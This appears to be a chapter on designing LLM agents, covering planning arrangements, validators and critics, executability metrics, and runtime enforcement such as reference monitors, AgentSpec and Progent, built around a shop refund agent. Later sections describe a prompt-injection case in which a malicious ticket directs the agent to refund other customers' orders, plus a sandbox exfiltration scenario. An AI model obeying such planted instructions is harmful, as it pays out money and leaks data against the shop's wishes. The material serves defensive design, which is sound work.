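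Their plan-and-execute agent was more flexible than the one in *MobilityBench*. The planner set subgoals, a ReAct executor investigated each one, and the planner could revise the remaining subgoals based on the evidence. The reflection agent checked its proposed diagnosis against the evidence and could then investigate further. The other two agents were Codex and OpenCode, coding harnesses that the researchers connected to the diagnostic tools. "Complete evidence" in the table means the agent collected all the facts needed to support the right diagnosis, whether or not it gave that diagnosis.

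| Arrangement | OnlineBoutique: correct | Complete evidence | Tokens per case | TrainTicket: correct | Complete evidence | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 81% | 68% | 55,000 | 55% | 38% | 129,000 |
| Plan-and-execute | 76% | 64% | 60,000 | 62% | 50% | 127,000 |
| Reflection | 84% | 68% | 77,000 | 57% | 36% | 231,000 |
| Codex | 86% | 83% | 126,000 | 67% | 81% | 205,000 |
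| OpenCode | 84% | 81% | 106,000 | 63% | 71% | 361,000 |

Planning lowered accuracy by 5 points on the smaller system and raised it by 7 on the larger one. Subgoals may help an agent keep track of an investigation across 41 services, but Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also report one figure per arrangement, with no range across repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

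The token savings seen in *MobilityBench* largely disappeared here. Plan-and-execute used about 10 percent more tokens than ReAct on OnlineBoutique and 2 percent fewer on TrainTicket. The tasks differ too much from those in *MobilityBench* for a direct comparison, but we would expect a system to use more tokens when the planner keeps revisiting its plan and the executor runs its own loop.

Reflection used 78 percent more tokens than ReAct on TrainTicket and was 2 points more accurate, but it collected complete evidence slightly less often. Codex had the best results on both systems. It differs from the ReAct agent in how it manages context and organises its work, so its lead can't be credited to any one part of its design. OpenCode used far more tokens than Codex on TrainTicket and did worse.

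### Whether agents follow the plans they write

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld is the text game of household chores on which Yao and colleagues tested ReAct. Mind2Web and WebArena contain tasks on websites, and in SWE-bench Verified agents repair reported bugs in real software. The researchers had each model write a plan, then included the plan in a ReAct agent's prompt. A rule-based checker then tested whether the agent had carried out every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

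Most runs failed this check. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents followed 12 to 45 percent of their plans, depending on the model and the benchmark. The share was higher on WebArena, although the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures there. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 percent of plans with six or seven.

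These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and the checker agreed only weakly with each of them. Departing from a plan also isn't always a mistake. An agent that has to wash a mug can reasonably skip that step if it finds the mug already clean.

The researchers then ran the same models with executors that enforced the plan. These are the success rates, in percent, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

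| Arrangement | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 44.0 | 5.8 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 3.8 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Fixed plan | 55.6 | 4.8 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Plan with replanning | 63.3 | 5.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchical plan | 84.0 | 4.1 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search over several plans | 91.8 | 5.7 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| Three ReAct runs, judge picks one | 52.6 | 5.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
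| Three ReAct runs, at least one succeeds | 60.0 | 7.7 | 51.3 | 59.4 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference, changing success by at most 5 points in each of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and it lowered success for all three models on Mind2Web. Enforcing a fixed plan did better than plain ReAct in seven combinations and worse in five, though some of the gains were very large, such as Gemma-4-26B's rise from 11 to 52 percent on ALFWorld. Replanning beat a fixed plan for every model on ALFWorld but in only four of the nine other combinations, so being able to revise a plan doesn't reliably make an agent more successful.

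Oota and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come from how an agent executes its plan. Their most striking figure, a rise from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld, compares a single run, with the plan in the prompt, to a search that makes several attempts. Their SWE-bench results also cast doubt on how much completing the plan matters. DeepSeek's hierarchical agent planned an average of 13.7 subgoals per bug, completed 2.0 and finished the whole plan in 0.5 percent of cases, but it still repaired more bugs than any other single arrangement. It may have benefited from concentrating on one subgoal at a time.

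The quality of the written plan was not a good guide to success either. Another model rated the ALFWorld plans of two of the models, and the correlation between these ratings and success was at most 0.18. So the shop's clerk can read a plan and see that it contains two refunds, but can't easily tell whether it will settle the ticket.

### Several attempts and a judge

In the search arrangement, the planner writes up to four plans and the harness runs each in a fresh copy of the environment. A judge model then scores the runs against a rubric and picks one, without seeing the benchmark's results. Search averaged 3.35 attempts per task, so any good results could come from the plans, the extra attempts or the judge.

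Oota and colleagues partly separated these explanations by running ReAct three times with two of the models and letting the same judge choose. They also counted how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the score a perfect judge would get.

On ALFWorld, extra attempts explain only a small part of DeepSeek's result. Even a perfect judge would have raised ReAct to 60 percent, compared with 91.8 percent for search. The agent often doesn't know where an object is, and competing plans can send it to different places, such as the fridge or the countertop to find a tomato. Search had a smaller advantage with Qwen3.6-35B, at 79.6 percent against 75.8 percent for ReAct with a perfect judge. With Gemma-4-26B, search did worse than hierarchical planning.

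On SWE-bench, running ReAct three times and having a judge choose one result did slightly better than search for both models. With DeepSeek, at least one of the three runs repaired the bug in 51.3 percent of cases, but the judge's choice was correct in only 41.0 percent. A better judge would therefore have helped more than switching to search.

The WebArena results are harder to interpret. Search beat the judged ReAct runs by 12.8 points with DeepSeek and 19.1 with Qwen, but with DeepSeek, at least one of the three ReAct runs succeeded about as often as search did. The judge often failed to pick the successful run, and it isn't clear why the judge did better with search. Search also had about four attempts per task here, compared with three for ReAct.

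None of the arrangements did well on Mind2Web, where the highest success rate for any model was 14.7 percent. Agents have to choose the right page element at every step, and Oota and colleagues suggest that mistakes in those choices can affect success more than the choice of plan does.

The researchers also tested whether a model can choose the right arrangement for each task. The models' choices worked no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. Even perfect choices might add little, because running the best single arrangement three times, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, came within three points of trying all four arrangements once each. A team would do better to test the arrangements on its own tasks and settle on one than to let the model choose each time.

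Search requires an environment the harness can reset. The shop can't try four refund plans and keep the best, because running each one might pay the customer. It could search in a simulation, or try different ways of fetching data before it pays anyone.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

The evidence for fixed plans is strongest when the user states the constraints at the start and the steps are familiar, as in route requests with explicit preferences. For payments, their main appeal is that someone can review the plan before it runs. None of these studies measured how many harmful actions such a review would prevent, so the argument for using fixed plans for payments is based on what a reviewer can see, not on test results.

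ReAct is a better choice when each result determines what to look up next and a wrong call does little harm. Most of the models did better with it on the map tasks. For long investigations across many components, there is some evidence for using subgoals that the planner can revise, but it comes only from the TrainTicket results. On SWE-bench, hierarchical planning was the best single arrangement for all three models, although it generally used more tokens than ReAct. Search is most promising when the agent has to explore and the harness can restart from a clean copy, but its success depends on the model and the judge.

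The shop could use a fixed plan for ordinary damaged-item tickets. For an unusual one, such as the two swapped parcels, a ReAct loop with access only to `read_ticket` and `get_order` could first establish what happened. The planner could then write a short fixed plan for the refund and the email. Because the agent would already have read the customer's text, which could influence the plan, the shop would need to check the plan against the order before issuing the refund.

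## Checking plans and actions before they run

A plan for ticket 902 can look right and still contain a call that the payment system will reject. The verifier that should catch this can be ordinary code or another model call. The two catch different mistakes, and the measured gains from either depend heavily on the task.

### Validators and critics

A validator is code that checks the real state of the system for an action's preconditions, which are the conditions that must be true before the action can run. For example, an order must exist before the shop can refund it. A critic is a model that reads the proposed action and generates an assessment of it.

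Suppose the shop's system closes an order and opens a new one whenever a customer adds an item. The agent looks up order 4417, the customer then adds a bowl, and order 4502 replaces the old one. The agent's context still contains the earlier lookup, so it proposes `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=38)`. A validator for this call could look like this:

```
order = live_orders.get(call.order)

if order is None:               refuse("no such order")
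if order.status == "replaced":  refuse("replaced by " + order.new_number)
if order.refunded > 0:          refuse("already refunded")
if call.amount > order.price:   refuse("more than the customer paid")
```

The second test fails, and the agent gets a message with the new number. It can then call `get_order(4502)` and try again.

A critic that has only the agent's context will probably approve the 38-dollar refund, because it matches the ticket about order 4417 and the price from the lookup. To detect the error, the critic would need a tool for querying the orders. But it might flag that the customer asked for a new mug rather than money, which the validator doesn't test for.

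A validator is sound if every action it accepts meets its conditions. Soundness covers only the conditions someone wrote down, so the stale refund would have passed if the programmer had forgotten the test for replaced orders. The state can also change between the check and the call. If a clerk refunds the mug in that time, the customer gets the money twice, unless the payment system tests the conditions and pays in a single transaction.

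### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes making external validators responsible for correctness. It argues that language models cannot plan reliably or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting plausible ones. In its framework, a model suggests a plan, a set of critics tests it, and a controller turns their objections into the next prompt. The loop repeats until every "hard" critic accepts the plan.

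Hard critics are validators in the sense used above. They test correctness, such as whether each step is possible and whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and can be language models. The model that writes the plans also translates them into the formats the critics need and helps experts write down the rules of a domain. People approve those rules once, so they don't have to inspect every plan.

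Any plan that leaves the loop satisfies the validator's rules, however poor the model is, but the loop can end with no plan if the model never produces a good one. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, on average, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's unaided plans could run without errors and reach the goal. Their validator was VAL, a program that checks plans against a description in PDDL, a formal language for actions, preconditions and effects. With VAL in the loop, success reached 82 percent within 15 rounds on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70 percent on a delivery task. It reached only about 10 percent on a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan.

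Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared validators with a model that checks its own work. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, and 100 graph colouring problems, where connected points must get different colours. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

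| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Validator reports the first error | Validator, up to 15 fresh attempts without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers than when it made a single attempt. On the fourth, Blocksworld, self-checking helped, but much less than the validator did. In a separate test on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so a loop that relied on its verdicts discarded correct answers and often ended with wrong ones.

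The last column shows that a validator's explanations aren't always the reason it helps. On graph colouring, repeating the same question until the validator accepted an answer worked about as well as reporting errors. On Blocksworld, the explanations did help. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) also finds that feedback on specific errors occasionally fixes a nearly correct plan but does not reliably produce good plans.

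Validators are useful even when a model plans well. Newer models plan much better than GPT-4, so the claim that language models can't plan is weaker now. But if a model gets 99 refunds in 100 right, the shop still needs to stop the wrong one, and a validator with the right tests will do that regardless of how the model arrived at it.

### Counting invalid calls

Suppose the shop has no validator, but its payment system rejects refunds on replaced orders. The agent tries to refund order 4417, gets an error, looks up order 4502 and refunds that instead. The ticket is resolved correctly, so a test that measures only the outcome counts the run as a full success.

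Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, propose counting such errors separately. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments fit its schema, any earlier results it refers to are available, and the preconditions hold at that moment. Two measures follow from this:

- **First-error depth** is the position of the first call that is not executable. If a run has T calls and all of them are executable, its first-error depth is T + 1.
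- **Trajectory executability rate** is the share of runs in which every call was executable.

In one example, an agent has to delete a contact. It first gives the phone number where the tool needs an internal identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then searches for the contact, finds the identifier and deletes the right entry. The task succeeds, but its first-error depth is 1 and it counts as zero towards the executability rate. Ordinary code scores the run by replaying the calls, so the measurement doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

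Every run either contains an invalid call or does not, which gives a simple identity:

```
P(success) = qs + (1 - q)r
```

Here q is the trajectory executability rate, s is the success rate among fully executable runs, and r is the recovery rate, the share of runs with an invalid call that still succeed.

Rezaeian and colleagues work through this with Llama-4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, which followed unchecked plans on 200 tasks. Only 10 runs were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded, so q is 0.05 and s is 1. Of the other 190 runs, 138 succeeded despite an invalid call, so r is about 0.726. Final success is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726, or 74 percent. About 93 percent of the successful runs contained an invalid call, and the first call was invalid in nearly half of all runs.

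When a verifier checked its plans first, the same model succeeded on 79 percent of the tasks, a small improvement. Of the 200 runs, 175 were now fully executable, and about 90 percent of those succeeded. None of the other 25 recovered. A team that tracked only final success would hardly notice the difference between the two agents.

Whether the difference matters depends on the consequences of an invalid call. A rejected attempt to delete a contact wastes one step, but 190 runs with errors would be expensive in a system that charges for each request or alerts a person after every error.

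### Checked and unchecked plans

The Llama-4 Maverick figures come from an experiment with four designs:

| Design | What happens before the first tool call | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | Chooses one call at a time |
| Prompt Planning | A planner writes a plan | Does not have to follow the plan |
| Plan-Conditioned ReAct | A planner writes a plan | Uses the plan as an explicit guide |
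| Dual-Loop | A planner writes a plan, and a verifier accepts it or sends it back | Uses the accepted plan as an explicit guide |

The Dual-Loop verifier is a language model that checks plans against a list of faults: tools that don't exist, wrong arguments, values that no earlier step supplies, missing information, unmet preconditions and steps that contradict each other. It is a critic rather than a validator because it assesses plans without testing any calls against the live system. It also can't stop a run, because the executor starts without an accepted plan after five rejections in a row.

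Rezaeian and colleagues ran all four designs with three models on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. The table shows the percentage of runs in which every call was valid, followed by the percentage that succeeded.

| Design | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69 valid, 61 succeeded | 62 valid, 52 succeeded | 37 valid, 27 succeeded |
| Prompt Planning | 78 valid, 78 succeeded | 79 valid, 77 succeeded | 60 valid, 56 succeeded |
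| Plan-Conditioned ReAct | 47 valid, 94 succeeded | 35 valid, 93 succeeded | 5 valid, 74 succeeded |
| Dual-Loop | 94 valid, 94 succeeded | 96 valid, 96 succeeded | 88 valid, 79 succeeded |

On these tasks, following an unchecked plan raised final success well above ReAct, but it also made invalid calls much more common. Checking the plan first removed most of the invalid calls and changed final success only slightly, so most of the extra successes came from having a plan to follow.

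Checking the plan also reduced invalid calls on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which tools change a simulated phone's data. The number of runs containing an invalid call fell from 103 to 13 with GPT-5.4, from 129 to 8 with GPT-4.1, and from 182 to 40 with Llama-4 Maverick. The final success rate rose only for Llama-4 Maverick. It stayed at 62 percent for GPT-4.1 and fell from 69 to 63 percent for GPT-5.4.

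On BFCL, agents that followed unchecked plans recovered from invalid calls in 73 to 90 percent of cases, while only one of the 263 plain ReAct runs with an invalid call succeeded. Errors caused by a faulty plan may be easier to repair than errors an agent makes on its own. The higher recovery rate is still not a reason to prefer unchecked plans, because they lead to many more errors.

### Where the check did not help

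In the third benchmark, τ³-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under written company policies. It is the closest of the three to the refund agent. On its 164 airline and retail tasks, checking plans first brought no consistent advantage. With GPT-5.4, 93 percent of Dual-Loop runs were fully executable, compared with 95 percent for plain ReAct. The figures were 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4.1, and 51 and 52 percent for Llama-4 Maverick. Dual-Loop's final success rate was 3 points higher than ReAct's with GPT-5.4, 1 point lower with GPT-4.1 and 4 points lower with Llama-4 Maverick. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

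GPT-5.4 made so few invalid calls on these tasks that a verifier had little to fix. That doesn't explain the result for Llama-4 Maverick, which made an invalid call in about half of its runs. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that customers' replies make plans outdated, although they didn't test this. For example, a verifier might approve a plan to refund a customer who asked for her money back, but she then decides she would rather have a new mug.

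With the check, Dual-Loop also used 7 to 27 percent more tokens than ReAct on these tasks, and its model calls took 8 to 46 percent longer in total.

In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same initial plan for each task and varied only the checking. A GPT-5.4 verifier that could review up to five plans raised the executability rate by 0.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.8 to +3.0. It added about 41,000 tokens and almost three minutes of model time per task. A weaker verifier, GPT-4.1, left executability unchanged and lowered final success by 8.5 points. In another condition, the executor received a message that its plan had passed a check, although no check had been run, and final success fell by 7.3 points. The intervals around both drops only just exclude zero, but the drops are a reason not to assume that a useless check is harmless.

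### Agents that act without looking

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents attempt impossible actions. They wrote 50 tasks in plain English, such as placing patients in hospital beds or moving traffic between servers. Forty had a solution and ten did not. A validator checked every action against a PDDL model of the task that the agents never saw.

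In the offline setting, a model read the whole task and wrote a complete plan. In the online setting, an agent acted one step at a time and could query the current state at any time. An impossible action, such as switching off a server that still carried traffic, ended the run immediately.

GPT-4o had the best offline result, 77.5 percent of the solvable tasks, with a prompt to reason step by step before planning. It also had the best online result, 40 percent, in a ReAct loop. All four models did worse online, and the environment can't be the reason. An agent could have matched the offline result by using four queries to read the whole task, writing a complete plan and then carrying it out. The researchers set the step limits high enough for this.

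The agents queried the state before only 7.3 percent of their actions. In 58 percent of the runs in which they acted, they never queried it, although they had instructions to query it when unsure. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. A query would have exposed most of these mistakes. But the lack of queries doesn't explain why agents did worse online, because the offline planners couldn't query anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan.

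They also tried two additions to ReAct. In their version of Reflexion, the model writes a short lesson after each malformed call, and the lesson stays in the agent's context. In the critic design, a second call to the same model reviews every proposed action before it runs. Neither addition beat plain ReAct with any of the four models. With the critic, impossible actions ended 66 percent of runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67 percent without it. Each rejected proposal counted towards the step limit, so 15.0 percent of runs with the critic ran out of steps, compared with 0.6 percent for plain ReAct. The critic design also used 1.8 times as many tokens.

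These results may not apply to current agents. The researchers chose GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models because none was trained for long reasoning, and newer models may check the state more often. With 40 solvable tasks, an online difference had to reach at least 22.5 points to pass their statistical test, so they could have missed a modest benefit from a critic. They ran each combination only once. They also ended a run at the first impossible action, whereas most harnesses return an error and let the agent continue.

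The researchers recommend a validator that intercepts impossible actions and returns an error, but they did not test one. Such a validator would have stopped the violations that their own validator detected. It is much less certain that the agents would then have finished more tasks, since recovery rates on BFCL ranged from almost zero to 90 percent.

### What a checker has to add

The failure of the same-model critic fits a common argument about checkers:

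1. A checker improves a run only if it rejects something wrong that the agent proposed.
2. The agent proposed it because it lacked a fact or made a mistake in reasoning.
3. A checker with the same facts and the same abilities will approve the same mistake.
4. So a checker helps only if it has information or competence that the agent lacks.

The third premise is too strong. A model's output varies from one call to the next, and judging a finished plan is a different task from writing one, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes on a second pass. GPT-4, for example, improved its own Blocksworld plans by checking them.

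A weaker version of the premise has better support. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on mathematics, puzzles and knowledge questions. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones, so 82 percent of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is 22 points. If the checker also accepted 90 percent of the wrong answers, the gain would be zero.

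Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers and the largest when it checked answers from a different model family. Models tended to accept wrong answers that resembled their own reasoning. Models that were better at solving problems were even more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. None of the tasks involved an agent with tools, but the results suggest that a shop should use a model from another developer to check its refund agent.

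The critic in the experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues was the same model as the agent, read the same history and had no tools. It didn't help, as we would expect from the argument. The study can't show whether a different model, or a critic that could query the state, would have done better.

The BFCL results are harder to reconcile with the argument. The Dual-Loop verifier had the same goal, tool descriptions and summary of the initial state as the planner, yet with GPT-5.4 the number of runs with an invalid call fell from 106 to 12. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computation, which the experiment doesn't separate from the checking. The verifier's checklist could also be seen as giving it a competence the planner lacked, but if a checklist counts as competence, the argument fits almost any checker that helps and has little predictive value.

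The kind of check needed depends on where a mistake is visible. If a plan refunds an order before any step has looked up its number, a second reading of the plan with a checklist can find the mistake. Only a fresh lookup can reveal that an order has been replaced. The airline and retail results also fit this distinction if, as Rezaeian and colleagues suggest, the plans went wrong because of what customers said later, which no verifier could have read in advance. The shop could therefore have a model review each plan for gaps, but it should run a validator against the live order database before every payment.

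### Valid calls that do harm

A call is executable if the system will accept it, but an executable call can still be harmful. Suppose a malicious ticket tells the agent to refund three other orders. All three exist, nobody has refunded them, and each cost less than 100 dollars, so the validator for `issue_refund` approves all three refunds.

The validator's error messages could even help the attacker, because a validator makes an agent better at carrying out whatever it is trying to do. For example, if the ticket refers to an order that the shop has since replaced, the validator returns the new order number, and the agent's next attempt succeeds.

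Executability is also a poor measure of whether the agent did the right thing for an honest customer. In the airline and retail tests, 155 of GPT-5.4's 164 ReAct runs contained only valid calls, yet fewer than half of those 155 succeeded. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore warn that an executable run can still be unsafe, violate someone's privacy or go against what the user wanted. An invalid call, meanwhile, often does no harm, because the tool rejects it and nothing changes.

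To stop the three fraudulent refunds, the shop has to check whether this ticket entitles the agent to refund those orders. It could write that check as a permission rule in code, or use a separate model to flag payments that look harmful. Either way, someone at the shop first has to decide which refunds a ticket can justify, because the order database records only which refunds are possible.

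## Rules enforced where the agent calls its tools

The shop can stop the three fraudulent refunds with one permission rule that lets the agent refund only orders placed by the customer who wrote the ticket it is working on. The rule has to run at the enforcement point, where nothing written in a ticket can override it.

### One refund call, check by check

Suppose the agent proposes `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=38)` for the broken mug, and the shop now lets a clerk approve refunds above 100 dollars. The enforcement point could run these checks in order:

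```
schema       order is a whole number, amount is a number above 0
identity     the support agent is calling, in the run for ticket 902
permission   this agent may use issue_refund, but only on orders
             placed by the customer who wrote ticket 902
state        the order is open, not yet refunded, and cost at least 38 dollars
limit        up to 100 dollars: allow      above 100: hold for a clerk
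```

The harness supplies the identity, using the agent's credentials and the login under which the customer wrote the ticket. If the model supplied it instead, a malicious ticket could persuade the model to name a different customer. The mug refund passes every check. Other calls would not:

| Proposed call | What the check finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund(order=4417, amount="generous")` | The amount is not a number | Block |
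| `issue_refund(order=3980, amount=60)` | Another customer placed this order | Block |
| `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=38)`, a second time | The shop has already refunded the mug | Block |
| `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=83)` | The mug cost 38 dollars | Change to 38 |
| `issue_refund(order=4460, amount=140)` | The customer's lamp, above the limit | Hold |

When the harness changes the amount in a call, it has to return the amount it actually paid. The agent's context still contains the figure of 83 dollars, so the agent may otherwise email the customer the wrong amount.

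Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a guardrail system verified with the mathematical proof checker Lean, gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight before looking up its details. The cancellation may be valid in the current state, but the agent has skipped a required step. The system also prohibits some actions outright, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, even if the user approves.

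### Limiting what the agent can reach

Checks on calls work best when the agent has little access to begin with. The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, gives each program or user only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read tickets and orders but not to change prices or read staff records, so the shop should not connect tools for either of those. Nowaczyk applies the principle to the battery agent. Its telemetry tools can only read, its simulation tools can only simulate, and its commands to a vehicle must be reversible and stay within a cap.

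Credentials are the keys and passwords that a system accepts as proof of permission. A permanent payment key works until someone notices that it has leaked. The shop could instead issue a key for each run that allows one refund on order 4417 and expires after ten minutes, so a thief could do very little with it. *AgentCap* (2026) bases its enforcement on a similar idea, the capability, an unforgeable ticket that grants its holder a particular kind of access. It forwards a tool call only after checking that the agent's capabilities cover the call.

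If the agent can write and run small programs to work out partial refunds, those programs should run in a sandbox that contains neither the payment key nor the customer database. A network allowlist limits the sandbox to approved addresses, so a program that tries to upload order records to an attacker's website cannot connect.

These limits hold whatever the model outputs, because the operating system, the network and the payment system enforce them. But a misconfigured sandbox may not isolate anything, and data can still leave by email if the allowlist includes the mail server.

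### Three requirements from 1972

Engineers faced a similar problem when people with different security clearances began to share one computer, and any of them might write a malicious program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

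- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson shows how a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer, failed. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system, GCOS III, for tasks such as input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have helped, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

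The refund limit can fail in the same ways. If the agent can edit the settings file that contains the number 100, it can tamper with the check. If the agent also has a database tool that can write to the payments table, it can pay a customer without passing the check. And if the check is a large language model, nobody can fully analyse it.

Size matters because testing alone can't show that a system is secure. Anderson says that when expert attackers fail to break in, the only possible conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. A ten-line rule is short enough to verify, but formal verification is still rare in agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and identifies the limited integration of formal verification with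 runtime monitoring as a gap in all four fields.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. It proves that they can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules requiring that some specified bad thing never happens during a run.

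The proof starts from what such a monitor has to work with, which is the run so far. It has no information about future steps or about other runs. A rule it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it to others.
2. If a partial run breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it.
3. If a run breaks the rule, it does so after a finite number of steps.

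The rule "No refund above 100 dollars without approval" meets all three. The monitor can halt the run as soon as the agent proposes an unapproved refund of 140 dollars, because the decision doesn't depend on what the agent would have done next.

The rule "Every customer is eventually answered" fails the second and third conditions. The agent could always reply at the next step, however long a customer has waited, so the monitor can never establish that the agent has broken the rule. Halting the run would only guarantee that no reply comes. Schneider makes the same point with a seller who has taken a customer's money. Even a monitor that blocks everything else the seller could do cannot make the seller deliver the service.

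A deadline only partly solves the problem. "Every customer is answered within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a customer still waiting after 24 hours is a definite violation. But the monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent is halted. The monitor can enforce "within 12 steps", since it controls whether the next step happens, but it would do so by stopping the agent before the limit, and the customer would still have no answer.

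Schneider's result also applies if the monitor returns an error to the agent instead of halting it. Later theoretical work proved that monitors that can add their own actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, the harness could pass the ticket to a clerk whenever a run ends without an email.

Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any weaker one, but it may forbid harmless runs too. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks every action satisfies every safety property. A low rate of harmful actions therefore means little unless we also know how much useful work the agent still completed.

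### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. In their format, the hold on large refunds looks like this:

```
rule @inspect_large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check refund_over_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of a task. Each check is a function that returns true or false, and someone has to write it. If every check returns true, AgentSpec enforces the rule by asking a person, stopping the run, taking a predefined action or having the model reconsider.

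In one test, the researchers gave an agent 750 instructions to write risky code, such as programs that posted sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In another 58 attempts, all from two categories, the code did not contain the fault that the instructions asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91 percent. The researchers then reviewed each flagged program as if they were the user. They judged 58 of the 333 harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

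They also tested an agent that controls a simulated household robot. Adding rules cut the share of dangerous tasks it completed from as much as 79 percent, depending on the type of hazard, to zero, and lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The rule writers worked from descriptions of the risks in the same collection of tasks, so the zero applies to hazards they knew about.

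The checks themselves added very little delay. Evaluating them took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for code, where a typical run takes 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, where a typical run takes 10 seconds. Asking a person adds however long that person takes to answer.

### Progent: a policy that shrinks

AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule stops it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reverses this default and blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. A blocked agent normally gets an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue with the task.

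Since each task needs different permissions, a language model writes the policy and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For ticket 902, the policy could develop like this:

| What the agent has learned | Change to the policy | How Progent treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is to settle ticket 902 | Allow `read_ticket(902)` | First policy |
| The ticket concerns order 4417 | Also allow a lookup and a refund of up to 100 dollars on this order, and an email to the customer | Expansion, needs approval |
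| The mug cost 38 dollars | Lower the refund limit to 38 | Narrowing, applies at once |

Progent classifies a policy change by comparing the set of calls the old policy allows, A(P), with the set the new one allows, A(P′). The change is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If it finds one, the change is an expansion. As a result, the agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an increase.

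On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that task success on AgentDojo fell from 79.4 to 76.3 percent without attacks but rose from 54.0 to 61.3 percent with them. Planted instructions can divert the agent from its original task, and blocking the harmful call gives it a chance to return to that task.

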